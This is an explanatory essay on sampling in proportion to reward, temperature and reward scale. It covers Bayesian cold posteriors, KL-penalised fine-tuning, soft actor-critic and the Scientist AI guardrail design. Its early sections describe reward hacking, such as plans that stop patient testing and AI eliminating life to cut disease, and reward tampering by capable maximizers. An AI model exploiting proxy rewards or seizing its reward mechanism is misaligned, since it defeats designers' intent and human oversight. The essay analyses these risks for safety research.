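# Reward scale and temperature in systems that sample in proportion to reward

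## Sampling by reward instead of maximizing it

Reward-based sampling chooses among possible outputs at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen. The usual alternative, reward maximization, looks for the single output with the highest score. Some AI safety researchers like sampling because a score rarely captures exactly what people want, and a maximizer will select a flawed output whenever the flaw gives it the highest score. A sampler selects that output only some of the time. How often depends on a setting called the temperature, and the effect of a given temperature depends on the score's units.

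### Rewards, utilities and proxies

A reward is a number that records how good an output or action was. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a neural network so that behavior with high rewards becomes more likely. The reward may come directly from people who rate the behavior, or from a program called a reward function. Developers either write this function by hand or train it to predict people's ratings. Decision theorists use a similar number, called utility, to measure how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The same mathematics of sampling applies to both.

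A proxy reward is the score the system is given, which may differ from what its designers want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an apocryphal nail factory. When its quota was set by number, the factory made many tiny, useless nails, and when the quota switched to weight, it made huge, useless ones. In the paper's general description, people want an objective A but cannot write it down, so they use a correlated objective B as a practical stand-in. Increasing B raises A at first, but past some point the correlation breaks and A falls while B keeps rising. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

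An exploit is an output that has a high proxy reward but that the designers would reject. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI meant to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases, which could get a perfect score by eliminating all life.

Maximizing a flawed reward becomes more worrying as systems grow more capable, because maximization is a search and better searches find more exploits. Bengio makes this point in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post of September 2026, noting that a larger model, trained longer, searches better. A weak search may never find the exploit, in which case the flaw does no harm. The extreme case is reward tampering, where a system takes control of the mechanism that issues the reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that tampering is the best available policy for a sufficiently capable reward maximizer. Their argument concerns the optimal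 policy and leaves open how close real training comes to it, though they also cite weak forms of tampering by frontier models in engineered tests.

### What a utility function leaves open

Maximizers have a convenient property that some samplers lack. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over gambles. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles and has no circular preferences. Suppose also that for any gamble ranked between two others, the person finds some mix of the better and worse ones equally good, and that mixing the same third gamble into two gambles in equal proportion never changes which one the person prefers. Then there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u.

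The theorem fixes u only up to a positive affine transformation, so a·u + c describes exactly the same preferences for any a > 0 and any c. This freedom comes from the choice of scale. The proof assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Each outcome in between gets the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The preferences determine p, but the labels 0 and 1 are a convention, like the numbers a thermometer assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water.

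Multiplying every utility by a positive constant a and adding a constant c doesn't change which option a maximizer chooses, because E[a·u + c] = a·E[u] + c. Suppose the options are a certain utility of 1 and a gamble with a 20% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of 0. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 2 compared with 1. If we multiply every utility by 3 and add 5, the certain option becomes 8 and the gamble becomes 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 5 = 11, so the gamble is still better. The same algebra applies to an engineer's reward function, even if it wasn't derived from anyone's preferences over gambles, as long as each complete output gets one score.

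### Two samplers and how to measure them

A sampler starts from a base distribution, b(x), which is the distribution over outputs before the reward is applied. It may be uniform, or it may be a pretrained language model, which makes some sentences far more likely than others. For example, a base distribution might have only two outputs: a plain answer with probability 3/4 and a reward of 1, and an ingenious answer with probability 1/4 and a reward of 3.

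The proportional sampler, also called reward matching, draws x with probability proportional to b(x)·r(x), where the reward r is never negative. If two answers have b values of 3/4 and 1/4 and rewards of 1 and 3, both weights are 3/4, so the sampler draws each answer half the time.

The exponential sampler draws x with probability proportional to b(x)·exp(β·u(x)), where b is the base distribution and u is the reward. The multiplier β is the inverse temperature, so the temperature is 1/β. At β = 1 the two answers have weights 0.75 × e ≈ 2.04 and 0.25 × e³ ≈ 5.02, and the sampler draws the ingenious answer 71% of the time. At β = 0 the reward has no effect, and the sampler draws from the base distribution. As β grows, the sampler approaches always choosing the answer with the highest reward.

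Two standard measures describe how far a sampler has moved from the base distribution. The density ratio is an output's probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the base distribution. For the ingenious answer under the proportional sampler, it is (1/2) ÷ (1/4) = 2. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the sampler's outputs, which here is ½·ln 2 + ½·ln ⅔ ≈ 0.14 nats. Both measures are calculated from probabilities alone, so neither has units of reward.

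| Sampler | Chance of the ingenious answer | Its density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 25% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Proportional | 50% | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 48% | 1.90 | 0.12 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 71% | 2.84 | 0.47 |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 99.99% | 4.00 | 1.38 |

Papers use these terms inconsistently. A proportional sampler whose reward r equals exp(β·u) is an exponential sampler in u, so authors often describe either one as sampling "in proportion to reward", and a reader has to check whether the formula uses r or u. The meaning of β also varies. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls it the temperature even though it multiplies the value in the exponent, so a higher "temperature" brings the formula closer to taking the maximum. Elsewhere β often stands for the weight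 on a KL penalty, which is 1/β in the notation above.

### Why anyone samples

Much of the practical interest in sampling by reward comes from the wish for variety. Researchers train generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to build objects such as molecules piece by piece, producing each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. According to He and colleagues, these models are particularly valuable in settings such as drug discovery, where the reward is uncertain or imperfect. If the program that predicts potency is wrong about its top-scoring molecule, a chemist with a varied batch still has other molecules to test.

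Language-model researchers have taken up the idea for similar reasons. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and code with a reward-matching objective. On the mathematics benchmarks, their method outperformed two standard reward-maximizing methods, GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1%, and it produced more diverse solutions. *GFlowRL* (2026) continues work on the approach. In the terms above, the reward-matching objective in *FlowRL* trains an exponential sampler whose target is a reference model times exp(β·reward). Zhu and colleagues set β to 15, a value from an earlier paper, and applied it to rewards standardized within each group of sampled answers. Their results are good evidence that sampling by reward can help reasoning, but they did not set out to test whether it makes exploits rarer.

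The safety motive is more direct. If the top-scoring output is an exploit, a maximizer produces it every time, whereas a sampler leaves some probability on every other output. This idea is older than the current methods; GreaterWrong's *Mild Optimization*, an index of forum posts on ways to optimize less than fully, includes posts from as early as 2011. But the probability left on other outputs can be very small. In the table above, the exponential sampler at β = 5 produces the plain answer only about once in seven thousand samples.

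### The Scientist AI and its comparison

Reward matching also appears in a prominent argument for the Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 for a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. It is supposed to be highly intelligent but non-agentic, with very limited means of acting and no preferred outcomes. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. Given a question and a candidate answer, an inference machine then returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

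The average weights each theory by its Bayesian posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. This is proportional to the theory's prior (its plausibility before the data) times its likelihood (the probability it gives to the observed data). In this design, the prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior and two theories fit the data equally well, a theory that is three bits shorter gets eight times the weight.

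Work on the design continues at LawZero, a Montreal organization that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scientist AI* a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that judges them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. Their training process never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

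The comparison with reward matching comes from the 2025 paper's case for the safety of Bayesian methods, which focuses on overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a proposed action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. Maximum likelihood, the ordinary way of fitting a model, selects a single theory under which the data are most probable. Since the two theories tie, it may put all its weight on the harmless one and estimate the risk as zero. The Bayesian average is a 45% chance of harm, high enough that any sensible guardrail would block the action.

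Bengio and colleagues write that the difference between maximum likelihood and the Bayesian approach resembles the difference between reward maximization and "reward matching with maximum entropy regularization", for which they cite He and colleagues. Reward maximization can end up at any one of several policies that score well locally, while reward matching tries to find all the ways to score well. The comparison seems right about coverage, since in both pairs the first method can settle on a single peak and the second spreads probability over several.

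The two pairs differ more in how they set the size of each bet. In the Bayesian case, the prior and the likelihood are already probabilities, so their product determines how much more weight one theory gets than another. A reward is only a score, so the designer has to choose how many times more likely a score of 3 should make an output than a score of 1. Proportional and exponential sampling set different ratios. Entropy regularization still requires this choice. In the version He and colleagues describe, the system maximizes reward plus a coefficient λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its actions. The best policy then weights each action by the exponential of its value divided by λ, so λ is a temperature that the designer picks.

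In a later passage on run-time computation, Bengio and colleagues mention that changing the temperature is one way to turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. This raises the question of whether the problem fixes a temperature for the second half of their comparison, as data and prior fix a posterior, or whether somebody has to choose one. The answer matters if, as Fornasiere and colleagues hold, a classifier trained by ordinary log likelihood has no goals, but one that "artificially places double the weight on one class" does have a preference. By that standard, a freely chosen multiplier on reward deserves some suspicion.

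### A thousand plans

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for plans to reduce infections on its wards and scores each plan by the fall in reported cases. The base distribution over the 1,000 possible plans is uniform, so each has probability 0.001.

| Plans | Number | Proxy reward | Share of the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that change nothing | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Good plans | 99 | 1 | 9.9% |
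| The exploit: stop testing patients | 1 | 10 | 0.1% |

A maximizer stops the testing every time. A random draw from the base distribution does so only once in a thousand tries, but nine times out of ten it returns a plan that does nothing. Sampling by reward is appealing because it might make good plans common while keeping the exploit rare.

The scores 0, 1 and 10 are one way to write the proxy. If the hospital used units a hundred times smaller, the scores would be 0, 100 and 1,000. If it gave every plan five points for being submitted, they would be 5, 6 and 15. Each version is a positive affine transformation of the others, so all three rank the plans, and any gambles among the plans, in the same order.

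## Why a Bayesian posterior has a temperature of one

The rules of probability fix a Bayesian posterior's temperature at one, because nobody can rescale a prior or a likelihood the way the hospital could rescale its scores.

### From conditional probability to the posterior

Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of fair coins, which land heads with probability 0.5, and bent coins, which land heads with probability 0.7. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. How likely is it that the coin is bent?

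Let h be a hypothesis about the coin and d the data. There are two ways to calculate the probability that h and d are both true. Starting from the hypothesis gives P(h)·P(d | h), the probability of h times the probability of d given h. Starting from the data gives P(d)·P(h | d). The two products are equal, so dividing both by P(d) gives Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(h)·P(d | h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood and P(h | d) is the posterior. P(d) is the same for every hypothesis, so it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The rule for multiplying probabilities gives the likelihood an exponent of one, so nobody has to choose it.

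A particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 if the coin is fair and 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.00222 if it is bent. The prior is even, so the odds that the coin is bent are the ratio of the second number to the first, 2.28 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.69.

This posterior is an exponential sampler. Its base distribution is the prior, its reward u is the log-likelihood log P(d | h), and β is 1 because exp(log P(d | h)) is P(d | h).

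Changing how we record the data doesn't change β. If we record only the number of heads and ignore their order, both likelihoods grow by a factor of 120, the number of possible orders, and the factor cancels. Switching a measurement from meters to centimeters divides every probability density by 100, which also cancels. Taking logarithms to base 2 would change β to ln 2, but only because the reward would then be in bits instead of nats, and the posterior would stay the same.

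Multiplying the log likelihood by a constant would change the posterior, but it raises every probability to a power, and the results are no longer probabilities. Squaring the bent coin's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 for heads and 0.09 for tails, which add up to 0.58. Dividing both by 0.58 restores a total of one, but heads then has a probability of 0.84, which describes a different coin. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that this constraint is specific to probabilities, whereas a general loss function, which scores a hypothesis by its errors, has an arbitrary scale that someone must calibrate.

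### What happens at other temperatures

Statisticians sometimes raise the likelihood to a power w, so that the posterior is proportional to P(h)·P(d | h)^w. Here w is the inverse temperature β applied to the log likelihood, so the temperature is 1/w. The likelihood of ten tosses is a product of ten probabilities, one for each toss. Squaring it counts every toss twice, so if seven of the ten tosses were heads, w = 2 gives the posterior that would be correct after 14 heads in 20 tosses.

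| w | Seven heads in ten count as | Probability that the coin is bent | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No data | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 heads in 5 tosses | 0.60 | 0.634 |
| 1 | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.69 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 14 heads in 20 tosses | 0.84 | 0.679 |
| 10 | 70 heads in 100 tosses | 0.9997 | 2.51 |

Only w = 1 gives calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 69% chance happen 69% of the time. If we draw 10,000 coins of each kind and toss each one ten times, on average about 1,172 fair coins and 2,668 bent coins will show exactly seven heads, so 69% of the coins with seven heads are bent. A forecaster who uses w = 2 would give each of these coins an 84% chance of being bent. The log loss in the table, −ln of the probability given to the coin's actual kind, penalizes such errors and is lowest at w = 1.

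The same argument works for any data, provided that each hypothesis is true as often as its prior probability and the data are distributed according to the likelihood. The posterior probability of a hypothesis at w = 1 is then the fraction of cases with those data in which it is true. Any other exponent gives a different number, unless the data are equally likely under every hypothesis or the prior already gave one hypothesis a probability of 1.

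A person who plans to use an exponent other than one also disagrees with their own earlier odds. Before the tosses, their probability that the coin is bent, conditional on seven heads, is 0.69. With w = 2, it will be 0.84 once the seven heads appear. A bookmaker could therefore pay this person 69 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin is bent, with the 69 cents refunded unless there are exactly seven heads. If seven heads come up, the bookmaker sells the bet back for 84 cents and gains about 15 cents. Otherwise, the bookmaker gets the refund and loses nothing.

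A weaker kind of consistency doesn't determine the exponent. Using w = 2 for the first five tosses and then again for the last five gives the same answer as using w = 2 for all ten at once. So the case for w = 1 depends on treating the prior and the likelihood as real probabilities, and calibration also requires those probabilities to be correct.

### The Predictor's unique target

A sampler trained on prior times likelihood also has a temperature of one. If a proportional sampler has a uniform base distribution over hypotheses and a reward of r(h) = P(h)·P(d | h), it draws each hypothesis with its posterior probability. Its developers don't need to know P(d), because multiplying r by a constant doesn't change the sampler's distribution. In the coin example, the sampler draws "bent" 69% of the time. Squaring the reward would raise this to 84%, but the developers would have no probabilistic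 reason to do so.

In the comparison with reward matching, this argument fixes the temperature at one for the Bayesian posterior, but it doesn't determine a temperature for plans that have only a score.

The Predictor at the center of the 2026 work on the Scientist AI estimates a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. Bengio and colleagues start with a prior P₀ over causal models of the world, which they treat as programs that determine how some facts depend on others, and condition it on a fixed dataset D. The correct answer to a query is P₀(y | x, D), which has exactly one value as long as x and D together have nonzero probability under the prior.

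They also require the training objective J to be zero at this posterior and positive everywhere else. A predictor that counted all its evidence twice would generally give different answers from the posterior, so its loss would be positive even if it overcounted with perfect consistency. Engineers still have to build an objective that meets this requirement.

The target is unique only after the designers have chosen the prior and collected the data. Duplicated data can also reintroduce overcounting. If fifty websites reprint one news story and a model treats the copies as independent reports, it in effect raises the likelihood of that story to the power 50. The Predictor's data format offers some protection, because it records most text as a claim by a particular source at a particular time, and a causal model can represent one website copying another. The reprints then add little evidence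 and the exponent stays at one, but only if the Predictor learns that they are copies.

### The cold-posterior experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that lowering the temperature below one improved predictions, although any change should make them worse if one is the right temperature.

Wenzel and colleagues studied Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A Bayesian neural network instead has a prior over all possible settings, samples many of them from the posterior and averages their predictions. Wenzel and colleagues raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T. At a temperature T of 1/10, this is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power,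 which sharpens it. Researchers call the result a cold posterior.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs, temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss, and the improvement persisted down to 1/10,000. At a temperature of one, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network trained the ordinary way. On film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had also used low temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake.

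Poor sampling from the posterior is an unlikely explanation for the better predictions at low temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior and model they used for small test networks. A temperature of one gave the best predictions on these data, as the theory requires, and their sampling method agreed closely with a slower, more exact one. On the photographs, low temperatures still gave better predictions at every batch size they tried. These results suggest that the prior or the likelihood contains a false assumption.

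The prior did look strange, because each random network drawn from it put most photographs into the same few categories before any training. But changing the width of the prior didn't remove this effect, which grew stronger in deeper and wider networks.

### Rival explanations

Curation is one possible cause. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labelers that including a doubtful image was worse than leaving one out. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models this by supposing that S people label each image independently and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If one labeler would say "cat" with probability p, all S say "cat" with probability p^S. The correct likelihood for an image in the dataset therefore already contains the power S. Someone who assumes a single labeler will find that a temperature of roughly 1/S works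 better.

Aitchison tested this with a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 50 people had labeled each image. Training on one label per image produced a strong cold-posterior effect, and training on all 50 labels almost eliminated it. In a second test, on galaxy photographs, lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the images with the most agreement, compared with about 20% on a random selection. Both sets came from the same collection, so this is good evidence that curation matters. Some effect remained in the random selection, so curation probably doesn't explain all of it.

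Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) give a related explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. The usual priors assume that labels are much noisier than they are in carefully made datasets, and a lower temperature partly corrects for that.

Data augmentation is another possible explanation. Developers often train image networks on flipped and cropped copies of each photograph, and it isn't obvious how many independent observations those copies represent. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) concluded in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the cold-posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation". In their experiments, Bayesian networks performed near-optimally without a low temperature, and lowering it sometimes made them worse. This explanation fits the results on photographs better than those on film reviews, for which Wenzel and colleagues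 had used no augmentation.

The strongest evidence against a single cause is in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, where Noci and colleagues (2021) found that each of the three could produce the effect without the others.

Researchers also disagree about whether a cold posterior departs from Bayesian inference. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, found the benefit of low temperatures unsurprising and argued that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that this argument was wrong. Adlam and colleagues found that in Gaussian process regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, every positive temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior with a modified prior, but they found no direct equivalent for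 classification. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) defends a broader equivalence in which both the prior and the likelihood change with the temperature. Where an equivalence holds, tuning the temperature is a way to search for a better model whose own posterior has a temperature of one.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Curation and augmentation are both examples of misspecification, which means that no hypothesis in the model describes how the data arose. In the drawer example, misspecification can make the posterior predict worse than the prior. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, and 10,000 tosses give 6,000 heads. The fair coin fits this result slightly better per toss than the bent coin does, and the advantage accumulates over 10,000 tosses. At w = 1 the posterior puts almost all its probability on the fair coin, so it predicts heads 50%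 of the time. A forecaster who kept the even prior would correctly predict 60%.

More tosses would only concentrate the posterior further on the wrong answer. Changing w from 1 to 0.5 or 2 wouldn't help either, because the posterior would still put almost all its probability there. The right fix is to add a coin with a bias of 0.6 to the list of hypotheses. The posterior with w = 1 would then soon concentrate on that coin.

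Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, observed a similar failure in ordinary regression. Their model assumed that every data point was equally noisy when some were noisier than others. As the sample grew, the posterior favored ever more complicated models. To correct this, they proposed SafeBayes, which learns w from the data and tended to choose values below one. These values correspond to temperatures above one, the opposite of the correction that helped Wenzel and colleagues.

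We can't tell whether to raise or lower the temperature just from knowing that the model is wrong. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, misspecification makes low temperatures helpful only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it follows the training data too loosely.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added explanations without settling on one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) described the effect as not yet completely explained. The effect has also appeared in reinforcement learning. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian networks that learned to play simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures.

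*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect can occur even when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. The cause in their case is the mean-field approximation, a common shortcut for calculating the posterior that treats each weight as independent of the others. In linear regression, this shortcut makes the model too uncertain about inputs that resemble its training data and too confident about some others. A temperature below one therefore brought predictions on familiar inputs closer to those of the exact posterior, while unfamiliar inputs often needed a temperature above one. The exact posterior still had a temperature of one, and the adjustment only compensated for the shortcut.

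Even that compensation has limits in wide linear networks, where the same approximation tends to ignore the data. In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) studied rules that lower the likelihood's temperature as the network gets wider. Some rules recovered the exact posterior's average prediction and others recovered its uncertainty, but none of the rules studied recovered both.

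For simpler models with plenty of data, the temperature may hardly matter. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior concentrates around one answer, every w within a fixed range gives nearly the same predictions. After a thousand tosses of a bent coin, the posterior will almost always give a probability near one that the coin is bent, whether w is 0.5 or 2. The theorem also covers wrong models, where every w in the range gives nearly the same miscalibrated predictions, as with the 60% coin. Its assumptions don't hold for Bayesian neural networks, so it doesn't settle the original dispute.

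Anyone who abandons w = 1 needs another way to choose the exponent. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that some existing methods aim for good predictions, while others aim for intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate. Jewson points out that a single exponent cannot, in general, correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. One proposed method compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between exponents in a standard Gaussian regression model.

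The derivation of w = 1 still holds despite the experiments. One is the only exponent that follows from the rules of probability, and it gives the best expected predictions when the prior and model are right and the calculation is exact. When any of those conditions fails, another exponent may give better predictions. The best value then depends on the error, the amount of data and the questions people ask.

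This matters for the Predictor because Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one causal model in its class is correct. They argue that the class should contain every known scientific theory because it includes programs of any length. Their assumption is much more plausible than assuming that a drawer contains only two kinds of coin. But they acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the model class or prior is bad or the data are insufficient. They also acknowledge that the trained network will only approximate the posterior. A guardrail has to judge unusual actions and rare harms, for which data are scarce, so the reassurance from large samples may not apply. If the network's approximation errors resembled those of the mean-field shortcut, the guardrail could be overconfident about the unfamiliar actions it most needs to block. Bengio and colleagues propose to handle approximation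 error by using conservative safety margins and withholding predictions when uncertainty is large, which leaves the target's temperature at one.

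## Exponential sampling: the units of reward act as temperature

When plans have only a score, someone has to choose the temperature. Developers who fine-tune language models with a KL penalty choose it by setting the penalty's strength.

### The sampler behind a KL penalty

As Korbak, Perez and Buckley observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), training a language model on reward alone unavoidably collapses its varied outputs into a degenerate distribution. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If b is the original model's distribution and p is the new one, the objective is

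E_p[u(x)] − λ·KL(p‖b)

The first term is the average reward under p, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximizes this objective is the exponential sampler with β = 1/λ. To see why, let q(x) = b(x)·exp(u(x)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights b(x)·exp(u(x)/λ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(x) = λ·log(q(x)/b(x)) + λ·log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

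λ·log Z − λ·KL(p‖q)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p = q. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula using calculus.

KL divergence has no units, so λ must have the same units as the reward. If a hospital counts prevented infections and sets λ to 10, one nat of divergence cancels the reward from ten prevented infections. If it starts counting in tens of infections, it must lower λ to 1 to keep the same sampler.

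Korbak and colleagues' title suggests another reading, with b as a prior and exp(β·u) as a likelihood. But exp(β·u(x)) isn't the probability of any observed data, so the argument for an exponent of one doesn't apply here.

### Rescaling the hospital's scores

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(β·c), which cancels when we divide by the total. Giving every hospital plan five extra points therefore leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every reward by a constant a changes each weight from exp(β·u) to exp(β·a·u), which is the same as sampling with inverse temperature a·β.

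For the thousand plans with scores of 0, 1 and 10, the total weights at β = 1 are 900 for the plans that change nothing, 99 × e ≈ 269 for the good plans and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 for the exploit. The sampler stops the testing 95% of the time at β = 1 and 0.27% of the time at β = 0.1. The hospital would get the same reduction by leaving β at 1 and recording scores in units ten times larger, as 0, 0.1 and 1.

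| β with scores 0, 1, 10 | Equivalent scores at β = 1 | Change nothing | Good plans | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 88.9% | 10.8% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 5 | 74.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 0, 1, 10 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 0, 10, 100 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

No value of β makes good plans common in this example. Their share peaks at 13.6% when β is 0.46, where the exploit already has a probability of 8.6%. Raising β increases the exploit's log odds ten times as much as a good plan's, because the exploit's score is ten times as high.

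A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, and so a separate total Z. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts. If one teacher adds 50 points to every essay's grade and another adds none, the 50 points cancel within each of the first teacher's prompts. But differences in scale do affect sampling. If one teacher grades out of 10 and the other out of 100, then with the same β, the same difference in quality shifts the log odds ten times as much on the second teacher's prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point, noting that a different reward scale changes the balance between reward and KL penalty unless developers rescale the coefficient as well.

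### What Pitis's axioms leave open

"Boltzmann rationality" means choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(β·q), where q is the action's value, so it is exponential sampling from a uniform base distribution. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives this rule from principles of rational choice and finds that they do not determine β.

Pitis separates random events in the environment from the agent's own random choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to the events and, together with a requirement that the agent's preferences stay consistent over time, give the values q.

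Pitis requires that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two actions depend only on the difference between their values. This is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a third action can't change the ratio. A better action must also have a higher probability than a worse one.

These two requirements imply the exponential form. Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, and an advantage of one point makes an action three times as likely. The first action is then three times as likely as the second, which is three times as likely as the third, so an advantage of two points must make an action nine times as likely. In general, if ψ(d) is the ratio for an advantage of d, then ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exp(β·d) for some β > 0. The argument needs at least three actions, because with only two there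 is no second ratio to multiply by.

The remaining axioms concern the value of having a choice. Improving an option must never make the menu less valuable, and an action's probability must depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Pitis proves that a menu is then worth the average value of the chosen action plus the entropy of the choice probabilities divided by β. For example, a menu of two actions worth 1 each is worth 1 + 0.69/β. Pitis interprets the entropy term as the value of being able to choose, and acknowledges that the axiom linking probability to lost value is strong. Someone who rejects that axiom can still accept the exponential form for the probabilities.

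None of the axioms fixes β. If an advantage of one point made an action ten times as likely rather than three times, β would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30 instead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and every axiom would still hold. The theorem that gives the values also leaves their scale open. Someone who relabels a scale of 0 to 1 as 0 to 100 has to divide β by 100 to describe the same behavior.

Pitis calls this the "β-reward scale duality". An observer can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from an agent's choices. Developers who tune both a reward multiplier and a KL coefficient are therefore adjusting the same quantity twice. Pitis concludes that a claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. Choosing the β with the highest average reward doesn't identify the right temperature either, since that average never falls as β rises.

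Adding an axiom that units must not matter would rule out almost every sampler. Doubling the scale would turn an advantage of one point into an advantage of two, so ψ(2) would have to equal ψ(1). But ψ(2) is also ψ(1) squared, so ψ(1) would have to be either 1, which means ignoring reward, or infinite, which means maximizing it. Any sampler between these extremes that ignores units has to use something other than the difference between two rewards.

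The exponential form also depends on how well the independence axiom suits the problem. Pitis notes that the axiom fails for near-duplicate actions and that continuous actions require an extra modeling choice.

### Reward scale in soft actor-critic

Robotics researchers faced the same dependence in practice. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning algorithm with entropy regularization, so its ideal policy is an exponential sampler over actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) left the temperature out of the formulas in *Soft Actor-Critic* because dividing the reward by it has the same effect. They tuned a multiplier on the reward instead.

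"Soft Actor-Critic" tested different reward multipliers on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small multipliers, the robot's actions became almost uniformly random and it failed to make use of the reward. With large ones, it learned quickly at first, but then became almost deterministic, explored too little and got stuck with a poor way of moving. The paper used a multiplier of 5 for Ant and three other simulated robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid. It reports that the multiplier was the only setting that needed tuning.

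Each task had its own reward function, so we can't infer from these multipliers which robots needed more randomness. A humanoid with a multiplier of 20 could have a higher effective temperature than Ant if the humanoid's raw rewards were small enough.

Even a carefully chosen multiplier can stop being suitable. In a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that the size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. They therefore set a minimum for the average entropy and let the algorithm adjust the temperature to meet it. The temperature rises when the actions are less random than this minimum requires and falls when they are more random. The method worked across all their simulated tasks without tuning the temperature separately for each one. The improved algorithm also taught a real four-legged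 robot to walk in about two hours.

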